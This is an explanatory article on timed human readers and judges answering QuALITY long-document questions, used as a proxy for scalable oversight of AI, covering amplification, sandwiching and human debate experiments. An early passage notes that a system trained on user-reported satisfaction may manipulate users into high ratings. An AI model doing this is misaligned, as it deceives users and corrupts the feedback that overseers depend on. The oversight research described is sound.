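# Time-limited human readers and judges on long-document question answering

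## Why time a person who answers questions about a long text?

In timed long-document question answering, a person answers questions about a text without enough time to read it. Natural language processing researchers used this set-up to find out which reading questions are hard. AI safety researchers then adopted it as a stand-in for the problem of supervising an AI system when the supervisor cannot check everything it produces.

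Pang, Parrish and colleagues published the best-known version in *QuALITY* (2021). Their dataset has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). One question is "What is Russell's greatest fear?", and the options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. In the timed test, a person reads the question and the options, then presses a button to make the story appear. The person has 40 seconds to skim the story or search it for a word such as "fear". The story then disappears, and the person has five seconds to choose an answer.

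The right answer is that Russell fears being lost and alone. This is the gold label, the option chosen by a majority of the question's writer and other people who read the whole story with no time limit. When fresh readers answered a sample of the questions, again without a limit, their majority choice matched the gold label 93.5% of the time, so a patient person can find nearly all the answers. Pang and colleagues also gave people only 45 seconds to answer, in order to sort the questions. If a person can find an answer by skimming or keyword search, a program can probably find it by pulling out a short passage, and the question is a poor test of understanding the whole story.

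### A supervisor who cannot check the work

The topic matters for AI safety because, when no automatic test of an AI system's output exists, a person has to train the system by showing it what to do or judging what it did. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, argued that this fails for tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do such work, or take in enough of it to judge how well a system has done it. Waiting several years to see how the economy fared would provide feedback, but far too slowly for a system to learn much from it. A system trained hard on something easy to measure instead, such as the satisfaction that users report, may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

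Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, add that the supervision should stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Such methods are hard to test because no system outperformed people on all tasks when the paper was written, and on a task where a system does outperform everyone, nobody has an answer key.

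Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer each QuALITY question about a story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and let them consult an unreliable chat assistant. This is a form of sandwiching, in which a model's ability lies between that of unaided participants and that of experts who check the result. The participants had a capable helper they could not trust and no straightforward way to be certain of any decision, which is roughly the position the researchers expect future supervisors to be in. The researchers could still count mistakes by checking answers against the gold labels.

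A time limit is only one way to handicap a person. In the same study, other participants answered specialised exam questions and were handicapped by a lack of knowledge instead. A time limit is practical because an experimenter can set it to the second and then lift it, after which ordinary readers succeed. But it makes the analogy to supervising a very capable model looser, because a timed person could understand any sentence of the story if given a moment to read it, while the supervisor may face work that no amount of time would make clear.

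### Splitting the task

One family of proposals for scalable oversight works around a person's limited capacity by recursive decomposition. A task is split into parts small enough for one limited worker, those parts are split again if needed, and the results are combined. Christiano and colleagues built a training method, Iterated Amplification, on this idea, and they had long texts in mind from the start. Their example is a question about a hundred-page design document, which asks for the largest risks in carrying out the design.

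The person looks at a small part of the document and writes a subquestion, which a copy of the model answers. The person repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, then writes an answer to the original question. Subquestions that are still too large are split in the same way until each piece depends only on isolated facts in the text, so the person never needs to read all hundred pages. Meanwhile, the model learns to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, which gives the person better helpers later. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a compact version of the same scheme, in which a human answers a question with access to a model and the model is trained to imitate the result.

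For this to work, a person who coordinates several copies of the model has to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues consider that a modest demand, since even a 10% improvement from ten copies would give the model something to learn from. They concede that splitting an interesting problem into parts and solving them independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

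Their experiments used a hand-written program in place of a person, and the five tasks were small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. They say the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The results also don't show how badly one person does when confined to a small part of a long text, which a timed test can measure.

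### How much a person can read in the time

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. His estimate for fiction is 260, based on 48 people who timed themselves reading a whole book. The higher rate is consistent with fiction's shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute and fiction at 200 to 320. The often repeated average of 300 is too high. People reading in a second language are slower, sometimes below 100 words a minute.

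The studies found that reading rates varied more in short tests than in long ones but did not tend to be faster, although Brysbaert had suspected that people read faster in a one-minute test than over an hour. Reading time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. People can read faster, but only for very brief intervals. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, the median participant followed paragraphs of about 100 words at 790 words a minute.

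From a reading rate and a time limit one can work out the readable share of a text, meaning the fraction that a person could read at normal speed before the time is up:

readable share = (words per minute × minutes) / words in the text

A person who reads about 240 words a minute can read 160 words in 40 seconds and 1,200 in five minutes. Pang and colleagues report that their texts range from 1,500 to 6,000 words. The average is about 3,900 words, based on their ratio of tokens to words.

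| | Text of 1,500 words | Text of 3,900 words | Text of 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read it all | 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Readable share in 40 seconds | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Readable share in 5 minutes | 80% | 31% | 20% |

Bowman and colleagues describe the stories as about 5,000 words long, possibly because they mistook tokens for words. At that length, the share of a story that can be read in five minutes is 24%. Individual reading speed makes little difference at the 40-second limit, since someone who reads 320 words a minute still gets through only 213 words, about 5% of an average text.

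The readable share measures how many words a person has time to read, but not which ones. Brysbaert distinguishes reading from scanning, in which people look for the form of a word without trying to understand the text. He reports an older estimate that people scan 650 words a minute, which would cover about a ninth of an average QuALITY text in 40 seconds. He suggests that skimming may be a mixture of skipping and short bouts of normal reading, so that people find what they need if it falls in a part they happen to read. A browser's search function covers the whole text at once, and someone who searches for "Russell" and lands on the right paragraph may need to read only a fraction of the 160 words. A readable share of 4% is therefore the portion of the text that a person can read after deciding where to look, and it does not predict that they will answer 4% of the questions.

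In theory, splitting the text among several people suits this limit well. Twenty-five people with 40 seconds each could together read a 3,900-word story once. But none of them would know the whole story, and whether their 25 fragments are enough to answer a question about it would have to be tested.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A person who never opens the story will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Raw accuracy therefore flatters a timed reader, and it flatters someone who chooses between two options even more. The usual remedy is chance-corrected accuracy. Suppose that a person knows the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. The expected accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives

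chance-corrected accuracy = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This old formula from school testing scores blind guessing at 0 and a perfect set of answers at 1. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of choices per question, then subtracts the result from the number of right answers. Dividing that by the number of questions gives the same score, provided none are left blank.

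In the five-minute experiment by Bowman and colleagues, four of the participants averaged 49% when they worked without the assistant. Correcting for guessing among four options gives (0.49 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.32. A person choosing between two options would need 66% to get the same corrected score. The formula is mainly useful here for such comparisons. It does not change anyone's rank when everyone answers every question and the number of options stays the same.

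A fifth participant, whom Bowman and colleagues left out of their results, scored 89% unaided, or 0.85 after correction. Reading an average story through in five minutes would have required about 780 words a minute, far above the normal range. The person either searched exceptionally well or had some other advantage, so the same limit evidently does not constrain everyone equally.

People usually have some partial knowledge of a question, so 0.32 does not measure the share of answers they knew. Frary gives the example of a person who answers 15 four-option questions by ruling out one wrong option on each and guessing among the other three. That person can expect to get five right and ten wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ points, without knowing any of the answers.

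Attractive wrong options instead lower the score. A timed reader might search for "fear", find a sentence in which Russell worries about his sanity, and wrongly pick "losing his mind". A person misled like this on most questions might score 15%, which the formula converts to −0.13. That is worse than blind guessing, even though the person found and understood something in the text. QuALITY is prone to this problem by design, because its writers earned bonuses for questions that most timed readers got wrong and untimed readers got right.

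Dodeen (2005), in *Using Distractors in Correcting for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, proposed a correction that accounts for how strongly each wrong option attracts test-takers. It rests on the assumption that the most distracting option is also the most nearly correct, which may be reasonable for an ordinary exam. But a QuALITY writer has good reason to invent an option that looks right at a glance and is plainly false to anyone who has read the story, and choosing it deserves no partial credit. The simple formula is safer, as long as one treats the result as a rescaled accuracy.

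### Timed readers and timed judges

The person looking for Russell's greatest fear is a timed reader, someone who answers a question about a long text unaided, with too little time to read it all. A timed judge has extracts, arguments or a model's answer to work with and must decide which answer is right. The same person would become a timed judge if, under the same time limit, they also saw two sentences that a model had quoted in support of "losing his mind" and two in support of "being lost and alone".

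A timed reader may miss the relevant part of the text or misread it in haste. A timed judge doesn't have to find everything alone, but whoever chose the extracts may have wanted the judge to choose wrongly. Bowman and colleagues note that in debate, where a model argues for and against an answer before a human judge, the side defending a wrong answer is under pressure to present the most compelling evidence for it. Such help can make a judge either more or less accurate than a timed reader.

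A timed reader's score is therefore the baseline for a timed judge's score, not an estimate of it. When both have the same texts, questions and time limit, the difference between their scores is the effect of the help the judge gets. If the judge chooses between two answers and the reader among four, both scores need the correction for chance before they are compared. Bowman and colleagues' participants were timed readers when they worked alone and timed judges when they consulted the assistant.

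## How does QuALITY's speed validation work, and what did it find?

Pang and colleagues timed people to grade questions, and the data on the people were a by-product. They chose the texts, paid the writers and counted the votes to suit the grading, and these choices affect what the timed scores mean as a measure of human limits.

### Questions written to defeat a hurried reader

QuALITY uses 381 English texts that anyone may redistribute. Of these, 285 come from Project Gutenberg and are mostly science fiction, 66 are articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 30 are other non-fiction, including a book about open-access publishing. About 40% of the Gutenberg texts were well over the 6,000-word limit, so Pang and colleagues cut them off at a reasonable place, which means that even readers with unlimited time may not see how those stories end. The team also tried transcripts of conversations,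 but dropped them after the question writers said that small talk gave them too little material for difficult questions.

QuALITY used 22 writers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, after 169 people applied and 37 completed a paid trial. Fifteen of the 22 had degrees in subjects such as English, philosophy or education, and eleven had taught English or literature at a high school or college. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four options, for a total of 20 questions per text.

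Writers earned $12.50 for ten questions, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions. Most untimed readers had to agree with the writer's answer, most of them had to call the question answerable and unambiguous, and most timed readers had to get it wrong. On average, 4.2 questions in ten earned the bonus. After each round, writers learned how their questions had done and which wrong option the untimed readers had found most tempting. Two writers were dropped because too few of their questions qualified.

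Speed validation adapts an older method in which people write examples that a particular language model gets wrong. In 2021 models did so badly on long texts that writers would have learned almost nothing about a question from a model's failure to answer it. Questions aimed at one model's weaknesses might also have made the dataset less useful for testing other models. A hurried reader was a better target because a writer can imagine what that reader would search for and write a wrong answer that the search would suggest.

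Experienced writers wrote the questions and earned money when timed readers got them wrong, so the questions are far from a random sample of what someone might want to know about a story. Timed readers would probably score higher on questions that people ask for their own reasons.

### One timed trial

The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 148 people who took a qualifying test, 45 passed. The test had ten questions on a passage of about 3,000 words, and two of the questions were deliberately ambiguous. To pass, candidates had to recognise at least one of the ambiguous questions and miss no more than one of the other eight. QuALITY's timed readers therefore had much better reading comprehension than the average online worker.

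A session consists of ten questions, each about a different text. Readers can study the question and its options for as long as they like before opening the text, so someone who sees "How does Sara feel about the Chevrolet ad?" can choose "Chevrolet" as a search term before the clock starts. They then have 40 seconds with the text and five seconds to choose an answer, though they can submit as soon as they find it. Unanswered questions count as wrong.

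Readers are encouraged to search for keywords and to guess when unsure, and warned that they will lose access to the work if they leave too many blanks. Each session pays $2.25, plus $0.20 for every right answer, with no deduction for wrong ones, so guessing is always worthwhile. Readers earned an average bonus of $1.03, or about five right answers in ten, and their total pay averaged just over $17 an hour.

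Each session includes one catch question, which the researchers wrote themselves to be answerable in 45 seconds. Some quote a line of dialogue and ask who said it, so a single search leads to the answer. Others have three plainly implausible options. The researchers removed anyone who scored below 50% on catch questions in a round. They removed two people this way, both of whom had also done too poorly in the untimed work.

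Timed readers got 83.8% of the catch questions right, which shows that most of them were trying. They missed about one in six even though the answers were easy to find, perhaps because they chose a poor search term or ran out of time. Some of the catch questions may also have been faulty, since nobody checked them in untimed validation. The 83.8% is therefore a rough ceiling, and a timed score on the writers' questions is easier to interpret against it than against 100%.

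Five people answered each of the 7,620 questions the writers produced, giving 38,100 timed answers. There were at most 45 readers, so they averaged at least about 850 answers each. Each text came up a hundred times, so the same person must often have seen a text more than once. Someone who had skimmed a story for an earlier question would already know a little about it, which gives these readers a small advantage over a person who has never seen it.

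### Checking the answers without a clock

In untimed validation, people drawn from the same pool read one text carefully and answer all 20 questions about it. After each question, they also say whether it is answerable and unambiguous, how much of the text it requires, and which wrong option is most tempting. The work takes 50 to 60 minutes and pays $6.50, plus $0.50 for each question where their answer and ambiguity rating both match the majority. Three people validated each question in the training set, and five validated each question in the development and test sets.

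A question stayed in the dataset if one option had the majority needed for a gold label and most of the untimed readers called the question answerable and unambiguous. Of the 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. In about 4% of cases, the gold label differs from the answer given by the question's writer, a professional who had just read the story.

The difficulty label depends only on the timed readers' answers. A question is HARD if at most two of the five chose the gold label, and EASY otherwise. There are 3,360 HARD questions, or 49.9% of the dataset. Pang and colleagues call these questions "unanswerable" for people under tight time constraints, which is too strong, because as many as two of the five timed readers may have answered a HARD question correctly.

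The untimed readers had less extra time per question than one might expect, since an hour spread over 20 questions is three minutes each, including the time to read the text. Twenty timed trials on the same text add up to 13 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to read an average text once (about 16 minutes at Brysbaert's average rate for adults, or 25 minutes according to a talk by Pang and colleagues). Untimed readers read the text once and use that reading for every question, whereas timed readers start on a different text each time and can't use most of what they learned from the last one.

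### What the readers scored

The table gives the main results, with each accuracy also corrected for guessing among four options.

| Readers | Questions | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One timed reader | All that the writers produced | 48.2% | 0.31 |
| One timed reader | First round only | 39.5% | 0.19 |
| One timed reader | Last round only | 58.4% | 0.45 |
| One timed reader | Catch questions | 83.8% | 0.78 |
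| One untimed reader | All data from the main collection | 91.2% | 0.88 |
| Majority of three untimed readers | Sample of 367 | 93.5% | 0.91 |
| Majority of three untimed readers | EASY questions in the sample | 97.0% | 0.96 |
| Majority of three untimed readers | HARD questions in the sample | 89.1% | 0.85 |

The dataset's public leaderboard, which Pang and colleagues maintain, also corrects for guessing in this way, under the name "SAT-style score".

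The 48.2% includes the 883 questions that later failed validation. If timed readers did no better than chance on those, they got about 51% of the rest right. Either way, a single timed reader gets roughly half the questions right, or about a third after correcting for guessing.

The 48.2% accuracy of single timed readers is best compared with the 91.2% of single untimed readers, a gap of 43 points. The 93.5% figure is less comparable because it is the accuracy of a majority vote of three. The 91.2% is somewhat inflated, since each untimed reader's vote helped decide which answers counted as correct. Pang and colleagues also had texts redone when a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions, and they replaced all the answers from a round in which someone scored below 75%.

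The 93.5% figure avoids this circularity because the new readers' answers did not influence the gold labels. However, the sample covers only 20 texts. The rounded percentages are consistent with about 165 HARD questions, which would give the 89.1% figure a margin of error of around five points either way.

Half the questions are HARD, so a strict majority of five timed readers found the right answer only half the time. Requiring a majority therefore barely changed accuracy. A plurality rule, which accepts the option with the most votes, would do better because two right votes can win when the three wrong ones are split.

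Some of the 48.2% may not come from the 40 seconds of reading. Pang and colleagues trained a language model, DeBERTaV3-large, to answer from the question and options alone, and it got 43.3% of the test questions right, more than the timed readers did in the first round. People can use similar clues while they study the options before the clock starts. There is no corresponding score for people who never open the text, so one cannot calculate how much the 40 seconds added.

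Some evidence suggests that people do little better than chance when they guess on the HARD questions about fiction without reading the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges who had not read the story estimated how likely each of two answers was before they saw any arguments. In 91% of debates, they put the probability between 45% and 55%. But this measures the judges' confidence, not how often a forced guess would have been right. The wrong answer was also the one that QuALITY's untimed readers had most often picked as the best distractor, so guessing may work better on the dataset as a whole, where the wrong options are weaker.

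The proportion of HARD questions is 54.7% for Gutenberg stories, 40% for *Slate* articles and 26.2% for the other non-fiction. Length probably explains some of this difference. The Gutenberg stories that Michael and colleagues used averaged about 6,300 tokens, compared with about 5,200 for QuALITY as a whole, so a timed reader could cover a smaller share of them. Background knowledge may also contribute, because a reader might remember the politician in a *Slate* article from the 1990s but could not already know about a planet invented for a story. The figures do not separate these effects, but timed scores should be lower than 48.2% in an experiment that uses only the fiction.

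### How reliable is a label from five votes?

Five votes are few. Suppose that each timed reader has a probability p of answering a certain question correctly, and that the five answer independently. The question gets the label EASY if three, four or five of them are right:

P(EASY) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For a question that 40% of timed readers would get right, the sum is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317. The question should be labeled HARD because most readers would get it wrong, but it would be labeled EASY 32% of the time. If every reader guesses at random, p is 0.25 and the question is still labeled EASY 10% of the time.

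| Probability that one timed reader is right | Labelled EASY | Labelled HARD | At most one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (blind guessing) | 10% | 90% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 68% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 32% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 6% | 1% |

The more questions have p close to 0.5, the more labels are wrong in this sense. If p were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 16% of HARD questions would be ones that most timed readers could answer, and about 16% of EASY questions would be ones that most could not.

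In the extreme case, every question could have p = 0.5. Chance alone would then split the questions almost evenly between HARD and EASY, as they are in QuALITY. The even split is therefore not evidence that the dataset contains two kinds of question.

Other results show that the HARD label reflects a real difference between questions. In the sample of 367, the new untimed readers scored eight points lower on HARD questions, and a random division would rarely produce a gap that large. Without seeing the passages, DeBERTaV3-large also scored lower on HARD questions (38.2%) than on all test questions (43.3%). Some questions are HARD partly because their options contain fewer clues to the answer or suggest a wrong one, which would be true however long a person had to read.

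Noise in the HARD and EASY labels makes the two groups of questions look more alike than they are, so a study that finds a small difference between them might find a larger one with a better measure of difficulty.

### The readers improved and the rule stayed the same

Timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first of six rounds to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think the readers developed better ways of searching, which is plausible given how many trials each completed. But pay also went up slightly after the first round, and the researchers removed eleven people whose untimed accuracy was too low, most of them in the early rounds. Both changes could have raised the average even if no one learned to search better.

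But the writers were getting feedback and had a financial reason to make their questions harder. If they succeeded, practice helped the readers by more than 19 points. A test that separated practice from question difficulty would give new readers the old questions, or experienced readers questions from the first round.

Whatever caused the improvement, a question was still labeled HARD if at most two of five readers answered it correctly. A question with the first round's average success rate, 39.5%, had a 31% chance of being labeled EASY. At the last round's average rate, 58.4%, the chance was 65%. If the questions were equally difficult throughout and only the readers changed, an average question would usually have been labeled HARD in the first round and EASY in the last. A HARD label from the last round would then be stronger evidence of difficulty, because the readers who failed were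 more skilled.

The overall figure of 48.2% also depends on how the work was spread over the rounds. Each writer covered about 6 texts in their first batch, 14 in the second and 20 to 30 in the third, so most of the timed answers came from readers who had already practiced. A first-time reader would probably score closer to 39.5%, and might score even lower, since each reader had something like a hundred trials in the first round alone.

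### Why HARD questions are more ambiguous

Individual untimed readers rated HARD questions as answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for EASY questions. The difference is small, but doubts were about one and a half times as common for HARD questions. The new readers' majority answer also differed from the gold label more often on HARD questions (about 18 of the 165 in the sample) than on EASY ones (about 6 of 202).

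The labeling method would produce such a difference even if writers wrote ambiguous questions no more often when they aimed for difficulty. Suppose that 40 questions in a thousand have the wrong gold label. A timed reader who finds the true answer to one of these gets no credit, so at best timed readers choose the gold answer at about the rate of guessing, and 36 of the 40 end up HARD. If the 960 sound questions divide evenly, the HARD group has 36 faulty questions out of 516, or 7%, and the EASY group has 4 out of 484, or less than 1%. Questions with two defensible answers have a milder form of this problem, since some competent readers will choose the answer that does not count.

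The problem affects any dataset that keeps the questions people or models get wrong. *CoverBench* (2024), a benchmark for checking complex claims, avoids selecting examples by models' mistakes because that would pick out a disproportionate number of incorrectly labelled examples along with the difficult ones.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on two existing datasets in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on QuALITY. They removed the examples that were easy for a given model. Five people had labelled each example, and the stronger the filtering model, the less those people had agreed on the examples that remained. The researchers could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

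QuALITY is better protected against ambiguous questions, because it discards any question that most untimed readers consider ambiguous. A question still stays in if one reader in three or two in five have doubts. The untimed readers' 89.1% accuracy on HARD questions therefore reflects both their own mistakes and disputable gold labels, and the two can't be separated from this figure alone. A group of careful people is unlikely to score much above 89% on these questions, so an assistant or a debate that brings a judge close to that level has little room left to improve.

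### Recounting the votes

Researchers can re-examine the HARD label because Pang and colleagues released every timed answer for the training and development sets, though they withheld those for the test set. The release contains about 23,000 answers to 4,609 questions, each with a batch number and an anonymous code for the person who gave the answer.

One can use these data to check how far the votes depart from chance. If every question had p = 0.5, all five readers would be right on about 3% of questions and wrong on another 3%. Larger shares of both would show that the questions differ in difficulty.

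A stricter rule would keep only the questions that at most one timed reader got right. Under this rule, a question that 60% of timed readers can answer is kept 9% of the time instead of 32% (last column of the table of probabilities), but more than a third of the questions on which everyone was guessing are also discarded. The rule doesn't remove questions with faulty gold labels, and would probably make them a larger share of the questions kept.

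Researchers can use the codes for people and batches to correct for practice. A statistical model can estimate each reader's skill and each question's difficulty together, so that a practised reader's failure in the last round is stronger evidence that the question is hard than a newcomer's failure in the first. The wrong answers readers choose also help explain why they failed. If four timed readers all pick the same one, the writer has either included a convincing wrong option or written a question with a disputed answer, but if their choices are scattered, they were probably guessing.

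Michael and colleagues used both the label and the untimed answers to choose questions for their debates. They required every untimed reader to have chosen the gold label, whereas QuALITY requires only a majority, and they left out questions that the untimed readers thought a sentence or two could settle. Requiring unanimity is a sensible guard against faulty gold labels, but it is a stricter test for questions with more readers. In their data, 59% of the questions had three untimed readers and 41% had five. If each reader agrees with the gold label 90% of the time, 73% of the questions with three readers would pass, compared with 59% of those with five.

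The votes used for such a filter don't show how well timed readers do on the questions that remain. They are biased downwards, because a question was included only if the original five readers did badly on it. On HARD questions with p = 0.4, those readers would average 28% accuracy, while five new readers would average 40%. Phang and colleagues found a similar bias with models. When they filtered a dataset with one model and then trained that model further, it almost always ranked lower on the remaining examples than on the full set. An experimenter who needs a timed baseline on HARD questions therefore has to time new people on them.

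## Do extracts and arguments help a judge who has no time to read?

A timed judge can't easily tell whether the person who chose the extracts was honest. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to deal with this problem. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

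In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried a minimal version of debate on QuALITY questions, with people in place of the AI systems. They tested whether a judge with 90 seconds does better with extracts from the story, and better still with an argument for each answer.

### Ninety seconds and two arguments

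Fourteen freelance writers read the stories, which came from a draft of QuALITY. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right answer and one wrong one, and told each writer which option to defend but not which was correct. The writer made an argument of up to 500 characters and backed it with one to three extracts of at most 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one they had defended. The published collection has 2,944 arguments about 1,472 questions.

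The researchers picked wrong options that at least three of the five readers in speed validation had chosen, or that more than half of the untimed readers had named as the best distractor. Some of the questions may therefore not be HARD, because an option that seems tempting to people who know the story does not always fool people who are searching it.

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had scored above 90% on a test with short passages. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked. Once they started the clock, they had 90 seconds with the full story. Everything then disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to choose.

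In one condition, people were timed readers with only the story. In another, they also saw the extracts for both options and could click an extract to jump to it, highlighted, in the story. The full condition added the two arguments. Three people answered each question, and nobody judged the same question in more than one condition. About a tenth of the trials were catch questions. For judges with extracts, these paired the wrong option with material from an unrelated question. The median participant got 88.9% of these right, so most were making an effort.

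### Si and the Kudos Room

The published example concerns Si Pond, a newly retired space pilot in a science-fiction story. The question is what clearly showed that he was humble. The right answer is that he did not realise he would be a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room. The wrong answer is that he behaved quaintly at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

The writer who defends the right answer quotes three passages from the bar scene. Si sips a drink and thinks that he used to dream of this in his space craft. A young woman notices his space pin, and her change of tone unsettles him. She is then amazed to meet the famous Seymour Pond, which pleases him. The writer concludes that Si looks up to the place, plays down his own status and is as star-struck by her beauty as she is by his fame.

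The opposing writer concludes that Si cares little for prestige or luxury, quoting passages in which he prefers to retire on a small income, does not share other people's idea of a decent income, and would have liked a more tangible reward than a watch.

All six extracts come from the story, and neither set settles the question. Si's confusion is some evidence that he had not expected anyone to make a fuss of him. But enjoying a drink in a smart bar is not humility, and being gratified by recognition is close to the opposite. The extracts for the wrong answer suggest a modest man, yet they describe nothing quaint that he did at the banquet. A judge might notice this by checking each set against the exact wording of its option, but one who asks only which set makes Si sound humbler could easily pick the gold watch.

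The two arguments total about 165 words and the six extracts about 200. At 240 words a minute, reading them all takes about a minute and a half, which is the entire time limit, so a judge who does this has no time left for the story.

### What the extracts and arguments added

The table gives accuracy according to how the wrong option had qualified.

| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and extracts | Story, extracts and arguments |
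|---|---|---|---|
| Both timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Extracts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every row. Judges who also saw arguments did 2 to 5 points worse than judges with extracts alone, but still better than people with only the story. About half of the questions are in the top row. If the rest are split evenly among the other rows, overall accuracy was roughly 67% with only the story, 73% with extracts, and 71% with extracts and arguments. After correcting for guessing between two options, these figures become 0.34, 0.46 and 0.41.

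The corrected score for the story alone is close to the 0.31 of QuALITY's timed readers, who had half as much time. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different people and each question here had an especially tempting wrong option.

If all 1,472 questions had three answers in each condition, there were about 4,400 answers per condition, and chance alone could produce a difference of about two points. The gain from extracts is much larger than that. The loss from arguments is close to two points, so the arguments may have had no effect or done slight harm. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

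People who saw only the story (the story-only column) did best on questions where the wrong option had fooled only QuALITY's timed readers. This is surprising because the two groups did nearly the same task, so the story-only group should have done worst where the timed readers had been fooled. Parrish and colleagues say that they have no compelling explanation. Perhaps an option that fools people at 45 seconds but does not tempt anyone who knows the story is weak, and a slightly longer look exposes it. Luck in the original five votes probably contributed too.

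### Did the judges read the arguments?

The median time to answer was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with extracts, and 57 with extracts and arguments. Arguments as long as those in the Si example would take about 40 seconds to read, but adding arguments raised the median by only three seconds. Most judges must have skimmed or skipped the arguments, or spent less time on the story.

Ninety-one people who had worked in all three conditions completed a follow-up survey. Fifty-one said they used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading, and 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. People who said they read the arguments were about as accurate as people who said they ignored them. However, people who said they read the extracts were significantly more accurate than those who did not.

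Judges had reason to mistrust the arguments, since one in every pair defended a wrong answer and its writer earned five times the usual bonus for succeeding. But a judge who ignores all arguments also loses any help from the honest ones. Parrish and colleagues call this an unintended consequence of their design.

Each additional extract also made judges about 4 points more likely to choose the option it supported when they saw arguments, and about 3 points more likely when they saw only extracts. Ten more words of argument raised that likelihood by about 1 point. Arguments for wrong answers were just as long as arguments for right ones, so judges could not use length to tell which answer was right.

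Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers never saw each other's work and so, unlike opponents in a courtroom or a debate, could not attack it. Nobody pointed out, for instance, that the extracts about Si's pension had nothing to do with the banquet.

### Adding a rebuttal and more time

Later the same year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired new writers to attack the existing arguments one by one, and the writers could add further extracts. A writer earned 20 cents for each judge who chose the right answer as a result, and 75 cents for each judge who chose a wrong answer or abstained.

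They also chose the judges more carefully. From 144 applicants on Upwork they hired 32, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and after a pilot they kept the more accurate half. These 16 had five minutes for each judgment, a limit the researchers based on the same people's times in the pilot. Three-quarters of the initial judgments on the arguments had taken at most 101 seconds, and three-quarters of the judgments with the story had taken at most 195, about five minutes in total.

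A judge answered each question twice, first with the opening material and again after the rebuttals appeared. For comparison, judges on other questions saw the story and the extracts without any arguments. They gave their answers on a seven-point slider that ran from complete confidence in one option to complete confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle.

Under the first bonus scheme, which Parrish and colleagues call "simple", a judge gained 60 cents for being right with full confidence, lost 60 cents for being wrong with full confidence and gained 15 cents for abstaining. They intended judges to abstain unless at least 60% sure. But judges were more confident than expected, and some had said in a survey that they did not like to appear indecisive. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter scheme that paid 45 cents, minus 55 cents and 20 cents. If p is the probability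 of being right, full confidence now pays better than abstaining only when

0.45p − 0.55(1 − p) > 0.20

which means that p must be above 0.75.

| Bonus scheme | Help besides the story | Judgment | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Extracts | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Simple | Extracts | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple | Extracts and arguments | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
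| Simple | Extracts and arguments | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Stricter | Extracts | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Stricter | Extracts | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Stricter | Extracts and arguments | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| Stricter | Extracts and arguments | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals. With arguments, they were also more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Under the stricter scheme, their final accuracy, excluding abstentions, was 83% with or without arguments.

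None of these differences was statistically significant. Once Parrish and colleagues removed the abstentions, neither the arguments, the rebuttals nor the bonus scheme had a reliable effect on accuracy. With only 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction. The experiment is better evidence against a large benefit, since the judges with arguments scored lower on correct answers in all four comparisons.

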